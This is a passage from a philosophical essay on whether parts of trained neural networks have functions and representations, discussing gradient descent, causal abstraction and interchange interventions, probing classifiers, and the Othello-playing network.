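The whole network has the clearest claim to a function. Its designers intend it to do something, the loss measures its output, and engineers often train several versions and release only the best, which is selection in a fairly ordinary sense. A single weight has a much weaker claim. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, 1 and then 1.5. Together they multiply the signal by 1.5, as would 2 and 0.75, or 0.5 and 3. The loss would be the same for all three pairs, so it can explain why the product is 1.5 but not why the first weight is 1 rather than 2. The function of multiplying by 1.5 therefore belongs to the pair, if it belongs to anything here.

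In one respect, gradient descent picks out individual parts better than natural selection does. It calculates a separate gradient for every weight, whereas an animal survives or dies with all of its genes. But each gradient shows the effect of changing one weight slightly while the others stay the same, and in training they all change together. Functions therefore belong more plausibly to circuits, which are groups of connected weights and units that do some job within the network, than to single weights. We could then use Coelho Mollo's method, which starts with the whole system and works down, to identify what each circuit contributes.

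Researchers also look for functions in *directions*. If a layer has 1,000 units, its activations define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the units. Training retains the weights that produce an activation and the weights that respond to it, but not the activation itself, which lasts only while the network processes an input. If activity along a direction has a function, it must therefore get it from the circuits that produce the activity and respond to it, much as a single splash of a beaver's tail gets its function from the mechanisms that produce splashes and respond to them.

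### By-products and leftovers

Not everything a trained part does is its function. Suppose we train the one-weight network on two examples, with a target of 3 for an input of 2 and a target of 2 for an input of 1. No weight fits both, and the loss is lowest at a weight of 1.6, where the outputs are 3.2 and 1.6. Training produced this weight because it brought the outputs as close as possible to their targets overall, despite leaving one 0.2 too high and the other 0.4 too low. These errors are therefore by-products, like the thump of the heart. The network's output for an input of −2 is also a by-product, because it was not counted in the loss.

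Information can be a by-product too. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its activations might only preserve the moves. A probe that had learned the rules could then compute the positions of the pieces, even though the network didn't use that information. In that case, training would have favoured the activations for keeping track of the moves, and no part of the network would have the function of tracking the board. Goldstein and Levinstein think experiments on this network show that its activations do more than preserve the moves.

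Leftovers from initialisation are trickier. A program usually sets the weights at random before training, and some may hardly change afterwards. If the weight in the original example starts at 1.5, the loss and the gradient are both 0, so training doesn't change the weight. Training also doesn't change a weight that feeds only into a unit whose output the rest of the network doesn't use, because that weight's gradient is 0 too.

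Training changed neither of these two weights, so we couldn't tell them apart by looking only at the record of changes. But if something had raised the first weight to 1.6, the gradient would have been 0.8, and the next step would have brought it back to 1.52. The second weight would have stayed wherever we put it. So only the first weight has kept its value because of what it does. It can plausibly count as stabilised on Shea's account. The theory that training works by amplifying useful patterns is harder to apply to it, because nothing was amplified.

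### Later training, copies and accidents

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. Grzankowski and colleagues think this later training, called fine-tuning, makes the model more than a predictor of the next word, because its developers have also optimised it for answering questions and giving advice.

Fine-tuning may also change the kind of function a model has. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), it is hard to find a function directed at the world in the first stage of training, which rewards predicting a sentence whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more optimistic about models trained on human feedback, since people can reward answers for fitting the facts.

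The old function doesn't necessarily disappear. If a prompt begins a popular myth, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, a circuit that completes the myth is doing what the first stage of training favoured and the second was meant to stop. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology. The brain's reward system evolved to make us seek things like food and sex, but he thinks that in an addict it can also acquire the function of seeking a drug. Harriet Fagerberg regards such conflicts as a reason to reject his theory. Garson answers that the traditional theory allows them too, because selection can favour a trait in individuals and oppose it in groups.

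For a network, the conflict seems harmless as long as we say which training we mean. Otherwise, the claim "this circuit is malfunctioning" is incomplete. A philosopher who thinks only recent selection counts could say that the circuit has lost its old function, as a penguin's flippers have lost the function of flight. But if fine-tuning barely changed the circuit, we need to know whether the circuit survived because it also helped with the new task or because the new examples never involved it.

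Copying a trained network raises fewer problems. When a company copies a network's weights onto thousands of machines, it intends each copy to do what the original did, and the copies have their weights because of the original's training. Copies fit Millikan's theory better than the original does, because she reserves direct functions for things that come from something like reproduction. If a company keeps copying one version because customers like it and stops copying another, the versions undergo differential reproduction, though at the level of whole networks rather than their parts.

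Finally, suppose a faulty machine writes random numbers to a disk and by coincidence produces exactly the weights of a trained network. The accidental network gives the same output as the trained one for every input. Nobody designed it, so it has no function from design. Like the parts of the brain that came together by chance, its parts have no functions on the selected-effects theory, but they could have them on Piccinini's theory once the network was useful to someone.

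Philosophers usually discuss this problem using Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that on Shea's view, Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from feedback. The accidental network may take longer to acquire content, because its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, whether it succeeds or fails, whereas Swampman's brain changes as soon as he starts to learn. The network could acquire functions if someone trained it further, or perhaps if someone kept it running because it worked well.

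No test on the two networks could show which one had been trained, because every probe and every intervention would give the same result on both. Researchers can find out what a part *does* from the network alone, but to find out what it is *for*, in the selected-effects sense, they need the training data, the loss and ideally saved copies of the network from earlier in training.

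## Which computation a trained network performs

Researchers need to work out what a part of a network does before they can use a training record to show what the part was favoured for doing. Two researchers with complete access to the same network could still describe its computation differently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes a test for such descriptions that builds on Chalmers's idea of matching causal structure.

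They treat an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule that sets the value of each variable from the values of others. To claim that a network implements the algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies which activations of that part correspond to each value. The researcher then intervenes on both the network and the algorithm. Forcing part of the network into some state, running the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same result as running the algorithm with the matching variable forced to the matching value. In symbols, τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ is the translation. If this holds for every intervention the alignment covers, the algorithm is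 a *causal abstraction* of the network.

### Swapping one variable

The main example is a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a yes, but two diamonds and a pair of mismatched faces get a no. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, B₂ is the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

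Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it implements this algorithm. Suppose its four inputs are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has two units for the first pair, H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and two similar units, H₃ and H₄, for the second pair. If the inputs in a pair match, both of that pair's units are 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1. The later layers use only the totals a = H₁ + H₂ and b = H₃ + H₄. With the signs of the output weights chosen so that the network solves the task, the output is y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), where 0 means yes. The alignment assigns B₁ to H₁ and H₂ together, with B₁ = 1 when their activations are equal.

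In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a base input but replace the activations of one part with those that a source input produces there. Here we replace the activations of B₁.

| | Inputs | B₁ | B₂ | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with B₁ from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

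After the swap, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so the algorithm predicts a yes, which is what the network outputs. This is a demanding test, because neither input produces a yes by itself. Aligning B₁ with H₁ alone fails the test, because the swap would replace a 0 with a 0 and the answer would stay at no. Researchers score an alignment by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

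Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained a network on the equality task and couldn't find separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂. The algorithm fitted only after they rotated the activation space, so that each new axis was a weighted combination of units. This raises the question of which parts to intervene on, as did the insect that steered by *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Geiger and colleagues' definition lets researchers redivide the network in any way that belongs to an agreed class, such as rotations, but doesn't specify which class to use.

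### Thresholds and labels again

An alignment must specify how to group activations and what each group stands for, so both kinds of indeterminacy apply here too. The labels are as arbitrary as they were for the logic gate. We could let B₁ = 1 mean that the first pair *differ*, and the algorithm would then answer yes if B₁ and B₂ were unequal. We can't use interchange interventions to decide between the two versions, because the swap moves the same activations whatever we call them.

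The grouping problem also arises in trained networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute XOR and listed the ways of reading their units as logic gates. Their results for one network imply that a unit in its second hidden layer has three levels of activation: below 0.151 when exactly one of the network's inputs is 1, between 0.151 and 0.397 when neither is, and above 0.397 when both are. The unit computes equivalence, giving 1 whenever the inputs match, if the threshold is set at 0.151, and AND if it is set at 0.397.

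This is Shagrir's three-level circuit, but it arose through training rather than design. Each threshold gives a complete and consistent account of how the network computes XOR. Under one, this unit computes equivalence and the output unit inverts it. Under the other, this unit computes AND, but the output unit doesn't use it and instead copies XOR from a neighbouring unit.

### How many explanations fit

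Méloux and colleagues asked whether the field's standards identify a single explanation. They chose networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, and searched in two directions.

They first looked for circuits that still give the right outputs when the rest of the network is removed, and then for consistent ways of reading each circuit's units as gates. A network with two hidden layers of three units contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in all. These figures leave out readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. They then started from an algorithm and looked for units that passed every interchange intervention. They tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 different alignments in total.

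When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement. In another of their XOR networks, 4 of 56 candidate formulas fitted. Two of these were NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B) and NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), which use the same units but reverse the labels on the intermediate values. The other two are related in the same way, so the four algorithms are really two. One of these computes XOR and then combines it with A OR B, which doesn't change the result. But relabelling doesn't explain every disagreement. If a unit computes equivalence on one reading and AND on another, the two readings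 give different computations, since no relabelling turns one into the other.

Such searches are harder to run on language models, but two studies from 2026 have tried something similar. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps to answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, he picked 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some questions, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the preferred answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where replacing all 12 units changed the answer in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. It happened more often when the model was less confident, though he chose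 the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data.

These subsets could be part of the same algorithm, because a network could store the value of one variable in two places. Yavuz's result is evidence against a single set of units being responsible for an answer, but it doesn't show whether the network uses a single algorithm.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared networks that do the same task equally well. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd, and all 30 were always right. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network whose activations carried the answer in more than 90 per cent of interchange interventions. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers also studied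 GPT-2, an early language model, and five models of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. By a stricter standard of 95 per cent, some of the five needed two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) and others three.

This variation is between networks, so it is much less of a problem for the idea that each network performs a definite computation. In each of the five models, exactly one of the possible pairs among the 144 heads met the 90 per cent standard. Knowing which heads matter doesn't establish which algorithm they carry out, but the result suggests that explanations in large models aren't always as plentiful as in Méloux and colleagues' tiny ones.

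### When the alignment does the computing

A successful alignment means less when we have more freedom to redivide the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if alignments are unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions. The most important is that every layer's activations preserve all the information about the input. Roughly, an alignment can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and put the network into a state that produces that output.

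This resembles Putnam's result about ordinary objects, but the causal tests that ruled out the rock don't rule out Sutter and colleagues' alignments, which are built to hold under intervention.

They also tried to find such alignments in practice. On the equality task, they trained a flexible, non-linear alignment on a network whose weights were still random. It reached an accuracy of over 80 per cent on this two-answer task, although the network itself couldn't do the task. They then used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, for example, the models had to predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear alignments reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model only began to get the task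 right after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect throughout training.

The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the alignment. For an algorithm that starts by copying the first object in the equality task, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent even with the flexible method.

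Geiger and colleagues accept most of this. They are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm even under a strange alignment, because the alignment still gives a researcher perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that not every true claim of this kind is explanatory. Their position is consistent, but it makes implementation too easy to achieve to settle the dispute between the semantic view and its rivals. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, something else must determine which of them matters.

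Sutter and colleagues suggested that researchers who expect a network to encode information linearly could restrict themselves to linear alignments, which include rotations. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear alignments can mislead too. They imagine adding a unit to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Nothing in the model uses this unit. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

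An alignment can connect the idle unit to the verb direction. Suppose (with invented figures) that the idle unit is at −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and that the verb direction is at −1 for both, with anything above 0 giving a plural verb. The activations are then (−3, −1) and (3, −1). If the alignment's variable lies along the diagonal between the two axes, swapping in the value from "the woman" moves the activations for "the man" by (3, 3), to (0, 2), and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", but only the alignment connects gender to the verb.

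The same thing seems to happen with a more plausible algorithm. To add 27 and 64, one can add the units digits, carry a 1 and get 91. If we swap in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, we should get 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the language model Llama 3.1 8B where swaps had this effect. But when they removed that part, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed two dimensions at random. This is strong evidence that the part isn't the model's carry, but not proof, because the rest of the network might have made up for the loss, as they acknowledge.

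### What selected function removes

Suppose for now that training can give a network's parts functions. The parts of the random networks then have no selected functions, because nothing has favoured their weights for doing anything. In those experiments, training shaped the alignment, not the network. If anything had the function of tracking the order of the names, it was the researchers' own program.

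Requiring a history of selection rules out attributing the algorithm to an untrained network, but it does not determine which algorithm a trained network performs. The same flexible method can align a trained network with several algorithms, and the network has a history of selection whichever one we choose.

Function is more useful against idle parts. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that solves the equality task in one step and copies the answer to the output. A separate variable, D₁, records whether the first pair match, but nothing uses it. We can translate this circuit into the two-step algorithm with B₁ and B₂ by recombining D₁ with the answer. Geiger and colleagues say that we might not want to explain someone's success by the two-step algorithm if they had solved the task this way. Function explains why, because D₁ makes no difference to the output. Training therefore couldn't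 have favoured D₁ for its contribution, and an alignment that relies on it describes something the circuit wasn't selected to do. The idle gender unit fails for the same reason.

A part's function depends on what it contributes to. The two dimensions that looked like a carry in Llama might help it predict other kinds of text, so they could have a function other than carrying. Showing that a part contributes to the right task also doesn't establish which computation it performs. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 units to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent. When he gave the same units their activations from questions about other cities, almost nothing changed. The model depended on these units, but their activations hardly varied between questions, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

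The hardest cases are algorithms that behave alike. Training calculates the loss from the network's outputs, so two algorithms that give the same output for every training example have the same loss, and a lower loss can't explain why a network learns one rather than the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews a well-known example in which networks learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Small changes in their settings or starting weights can change which of two quite different algorithms they learn, "Clock" or "Pizza".

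A defender of selected function can accept this example. Fish and mammals have different hearts, and the function of each part is what it contributes to that kind of heart. Similarly, a unit in a Clock network can have the function of carrying out a step of Clock, even though Pizza would have scored just as well. But this account works because the two networks differ causally, and we have to intervene on each network to find out which algorithm it uses before we can say what its parts are for.

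It is harder to choose between two descriptions when they fit the same parts of the same network, as with the unit that computes either equivalence or AND. Training kept that unit's weights because they helped to produce XOR, and either description explains how they helped. We could test which distinctions affected success, as with the plankton's movements, by replacing the unit's middle and top levels with their average and seeing whether the loss rises, then doing the same with the middle and bottom levels. But Méloux and colleagues trained their networks to match target numbers, so training adjusted the later weights to the unit's exact activations. Both replacements would probably raise the loss at least slightly, which would favour a three-valued function over either gate.

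Their experiments suggest that more demanding training leaves a network with fewer spare parts, and so with fewer explanations. Among networks of the same size, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates they were trained to compute at once rose from one to four, with no significant change beyond four. Even the networks trained on several gates had more than one explanation.

### Breaking the remaining ties

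Algorithms that agree on the training data may disagree on other inputs, so testing a network on new inputs can help show which one it performs. If a network learned the equality task from shapes and faces by a general method, it should also handle pairs of arrows, provided it can distinguish up arrows from down arrows. A network that had memorised particular pairs would fail. Geiger and colleagues think that predicting behaviour on new inputs is much of what we want from a computational explanation. They cite experiments where finding an algorithm's variables inside a model helped to predict which variations of a task it would get right.

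New inputs can also expose a bad alignment. The flexible alignment that Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names instead of finding a variable that the model used for all names.

But this has a drawback as a defence of selected function. A network's behaviour on arrows it never encountered in training is a by-product, so if we use it to decide between two algorithms, we are relying on something other than selection. One could appeal to the designers, who presumably wanted a network that worked on new examples, but they usually don't care which algorithm it uses.

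Some rivals also agree on every possible input. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a simple chain of units whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at the delay when each responds, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Also recording a single unit inside is enough to tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

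Another option is to prefer simple explanations, for example by allowing only linear alignments. This has some support, because a later layer can easily use information that is encoded linearly. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments, linear alignments also improved roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible ones succeeded from the start. But the carry in Llama shows that a linear limit allows too many alignments, and it may also exclude valid ones. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols and store each symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern and its identity in the direction, which a linear method would miss. Another way to favor simplicity is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a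 good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

I think downstream consumers are the best tie-breaker. In the hand-built equality network, the later layers receive only the total H₁ + H₂, so they can't distinguish activations of (0, 1) from (1, 0). This gives us a reason to group those two states together that doesn't depend on our interest in sameness. Looking at consumers also shows us that the gender variable is false, because no later part of the model uses the idle unit. Grouping states this way is easier in a network than in an animal, where we would first have to ask what a movement achieves, because a network's chain of consumers ends in an output that its designers have already divided into answers, such as yes and no or different words.

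Even so, identifying a unit's computation by its consumer doesn't always give the description a researcher hoped for. In the XOR network, the output unit receives a different number from the three-level unit at each level. The final threshold discards some of these differences, but the output unit's input still depends on all three levels. If we go by what the consumer receives, the three-level unit computes neither equivalence nor AND. We can establish this from the weights, without knowing how the network was trained.

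## When a network state counts as a representation

Knowing what a unit computes doesn't establish that it represents anything. To show that it does, researchers usually begin by training a probe to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, then test it on inputs kept out of its training. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that if the probe does well, researchers say the network has learned information relevant to the property. The score depends on the choice of probe and test data as well as on the network.

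Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, shows how a probe's success is related to the information in a network's activations. Let Z be the property being probed for, h the activations and H uncertainty in bits. The activations carry I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) bits about the property, the amount by which they reduce our uncertainty about it. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus the loss. Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Its loss is about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about tense.

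A probe's accuracy can mislead on its own. If only 5 per cent of sentences were in the past tense, a probe that ignored the activations and always answered "present" would be right 95 per cent of the time. A very flexible probe can also mislead, because activations preserve most of the input and the probe may compute the property itself. One safeguard is to train a probe of the same design on randomly scrambled labels. If it can learn those, probes of that design can memorise, and success with the real labels is much weaker evidence that the network represents the property.

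### Decodable but unused

Even if a probe decodes a property perfectly, the network may not use that property. Suppose a network reads film reviews and has two hidden units. Unit h₁ is 1 if the review is favourable and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is 1 if the review is in the past tense and 0 otherwise. The output is y = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂, and the network recommends the film if y is above 0.5.

| Review | h₁ | h₂ | y | y with h₂ set to 0 | y with h₁ set to 0 |
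|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, past tense | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Favourable, present tense | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, past tense | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfavourable, present tense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the simplest possible probe can decode the tense from h₂ without error. But h₂ has an outgoing weight of zero, so changing it does not affect the recommendation.

Training doesn't change this. The weights leading into an unused unit don't affect the loss, and the gradient for the outgoing weight of h₂ is proportional to the error in y, which is zero here. If past-tense reviews had needed different treatment, some error would have remained, and training would have made the network use the unit.

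*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether information is useful for a task, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. The information about tense in h₂ is in a usable format, but it isn't useful for recommending films, and the network doesn't use it. It could become useful later if someone retrained the network to sort reviews by tense. Somebody outside the network could also use it now. Baker and colleagues give the example of brain-computer interfaces, where engineers may prefer signals that correlate with an intended movement without driving any muscle. If a company kept the film network in service because a second program read the tense from h₂, h₂ might acquire a function, but it would be a function in the larger system.

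The opposite mistake is to infer that a network doesn't use a unit because intervening on that unit has no effect. Suppose a third unit, h₃, also registers favourable reviews, and y is the larger of h₁ and h₃. Setting h₁ to 0 now changes nothing, because h₃ still determines y. Harding warns that backup mechanisms of this kind can hide the effect of an intervention.

### Information, use and error

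Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to do the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Her test for the first criterion is whether a probe succeeds.

To test for use, a researcher reduces the information about the property in an activation and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change should make every probe for the property less certain, provided the probe reads activations in a way the later layers could. It should also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

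She illustrates the second requirement with BERT, an early language model, filling in the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us". BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose we remove the information that "man" is singular from its activations, and BERT no longer prefers either verb. It may have lost the preference because it was using that information, or because the same change scrambled what the activations carried about the sentence's grammatical structure.

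Existing methods satisfy these requirements only roughly. In one, researchers train a linear probe to detect a property, delete the directions it uses, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a non-linear probe can sometimes still find the property afterwards, and that the deletions can affect other properties.

Her test for misrepresentation instead improves an activation. She considers the claim that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping their other predictions the same. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word.

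An interchange intervention isn't a complete substitute for this test. If we copy in the activations from a sentence where "waltzes" is obviously a noun, we assume BERT represented the word correctly there, which the inputs alone can't guarantee.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts Harding's criteria but changes the third. The new version requires only that a researcher can copy information about a property into the activations and make the network more likely to treat the input as having that property. This is much easier to satisfy than Harding's version, which requires an error that the network made without our intervention. For example, we could copy a 1 into h₁ while the film network processes an unfavourable review, and it would recommend the film. Almost any state that the network uses will pass the new version,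 so the third criterion adds little to the second.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) has conditions close to Harding's first two but drops the third, that misrepresentation be possible. Harding follows Shea in thinking that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The 2025 paper replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the criteria for diagnosing representation needn't include the possibility of misrepresentation. That may be right about diagnosis, since before finding any errors a researcher can have good evidence that a state carries information about a property and that the network uses that information. But a state that couldn't misrepresent anything would be hard to distinguish from one that merely has causes and effects.

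### Who decides what is an error

Harding's test for misrepresentation relies on the experimenter to supply the true label and a measure of how good the output is. Selected function could provide a standard that doesn't depend on the experimenter.

Suppose the film network learned from reviews with star ratings, and h₁ is 1 for a sarcastic review that calls a dreadful film "a triumph". h₁ is wrong if the experimenter labels reviews by whether the critic liked the film, but right if she labels them by whether the wording is positive. The training record can help settle whether h₁ is wrong. If 2 per cent of the training reviews were sarcastic, a unit that followed the wording would have caused errors on those reviews, and training would have favoured one that followed the critic's opinion. The unit is then supposed to follow the opinion, and has failed to, whichever labels the experimenter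 prefers.

If none of the training reviews were sarcastic, following the wording and following the opinion would have reduced the loss equally, and we couldn't separate them using the training record. The toad's signal raises the same problem. The training history therefore sets the standard, but only as precisely as the differences in the training data allow.

Geiger and colleagues describe a related difficulty. Suppose a network almost implements the algorithm for hierarchical equality but treats one pair of different objects as the same, and so gives a wrong answer. Another algorithm, with this exception built in, fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no error. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the pair, but to do so we have to prefer the less accurate description of the network.

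They suggest preferring it because it is simpler and because the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Training is a system of this kind. If the pair occurs in the training data, the exception raises the loss, and further training would tend to remove it. This supports the claim that the *answer* is wrong more than the claim that a particular intermediate state is wrong, because training might remove the exception by changing a different part of the network.

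Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have trouble using this solution. They define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, as a search for causal explanations, which they contrast with explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood". In a purely causal account, we can say that copying a 1 into h₁ makes the network recommend the film, but we need a standard from outside that account to call the recommendation a mistake.

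### How far the evidence goes

On Coelho Mollo's two-stage approach, a network state that carries information about a property must meet three further conditions to represent it. The state must be a vehicle in the computation, so that differences in it affect what the network does. It must have a function in that computation, which it gets from the circuits that produce and respond to it. Finally, some further relation, such as a correlation that explains the network's success, must give it content.

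Many attributions of representation stop before the final stage. The table shows what a researcher can reasonably claim at each stage, and how Egan and a defender of the semantic view would probably interpret the same evidence.

| Evidence | Reasonable claim | Semantic view | Egan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds | The state carries information about the property | The state may have this content, but nothing yet shows it | A correlation that a theorist might find useful |
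| Changing the state changes the output as predicted | The state is a vehicle in a computation | Content may still be needed to decide which computation | Part of the computational theory proper |
| The training record shows that the state's effects reduced the loss | The state has a function and can fail to perform it | A possible source of its content | Background about why the computation is useful |
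| One correlation explains the success better than its rivals do | The state represents the property | The content helps to settle the computation | A good gloss for the question being asked |

The first two kinds of evidence are common, and the third is rare. Researchers often study networks that other people trained, and have neither the training data nor saved copies from earlier in training. In that case they can say "the network uses this state to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones", which is informative and makes no claim about what the state is for.

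A defender of the semantic view will say that Coelho Mollo can't always identify the computation before asking about content, because intervening on a three-level unit doesn't show which levels belong together. But the defender, Coelho Mollo and Egan would all accept the same experiment as evidence that the network uses h₁ but not h₂.

### A network that plays Othello

The best-known test case for these ideas is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received only the names of the squares played, not the rules or a picture of the board.

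Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and non-linear ones did well, so the network seemed to encode the board in a complicated format. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe worked well when trained to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or the opponent. Geiger and colleagues mention the two results as an unsettled case in the debate over whether networks encode information linearly.

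A simplified version shows how both results can be true of the same activations. Suppose the activation for one square is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Belongs to | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | player to move | +1 |
| Black | white | opponent | −1 |
| White | black | opponent | −1 |
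| White | white | player to move | +1 |

A threshold at 0 separates "mine" from "theirs" perfectly, but no threshold separates black from white, because each colour produces both +1 and −1. Telling a linear probe whose turn it is wouldn't help, because the colour depends on whether the two inputs match. This is the equivalence function, which a non-linear probe can compute but a weighted sum with a threshold cannot. The first probes therefore succeeded partly by doing a calculation that the network may never have done.

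Both research teams then intervened on the network's activations. Li and colleagues changed them until their probe decoded a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on that board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar effects by pushing the activations along the directions their linear probes found. So the network uses these states, which probing alone could not show. The evidence is still incomplete by Harding's standard, because she would want many plausible probes to detect the change and the outputs of probes for other properties to stay the same.

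The later layers also give us a reason to prefer "mine" and "theirs" to colours. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we state it in terms of the player's own discs and the opponent's. A network that used colours would need a separate rule for each player, or would first have to combine the colour with the turn.

Whether the states have the function of tracking the board depends on what training favoured. The loss rewarded predicting the next move, and a network that lost track of the discs would often predict illegal moves, so training plausibly favoured circuits for tracking them. The same argument doesn't cover everything a probe can find. When only one empty square is left, only the discs in line with it affect whether a move there is legal. If a probe can still read the other discs, that information makes no difference to that prediction.

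The last step, deciding what the state represents, is the hardest. Suppose a state indicates that the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move. It might represent a disc on a board, or it might represent what the listed moves imply under the rules. A computer program generated many of the training games by choosing legal moves at random, so those games had no physical board for the state to represent.

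The ant on loose sand computed correctly and still got its position wrong. A correct computation by the Othello network can give the wrong position only if the list of moves is wrong, because the moves and the rules determine the position. Suppose someone copies down a real game and writes one square incorrectly, but the resulting sequence is still legal. The network might track the listed game perfectly and so fail to match the physical board. But training never rewarded matching a physical board, so it is hard to see why this should count as the network's error. It seems safer to say that the network represents "the position according to the listed moves". Egan could say that "the board" is a gloss that makes the network's success easy to understand, and in this case her description seems accurate.

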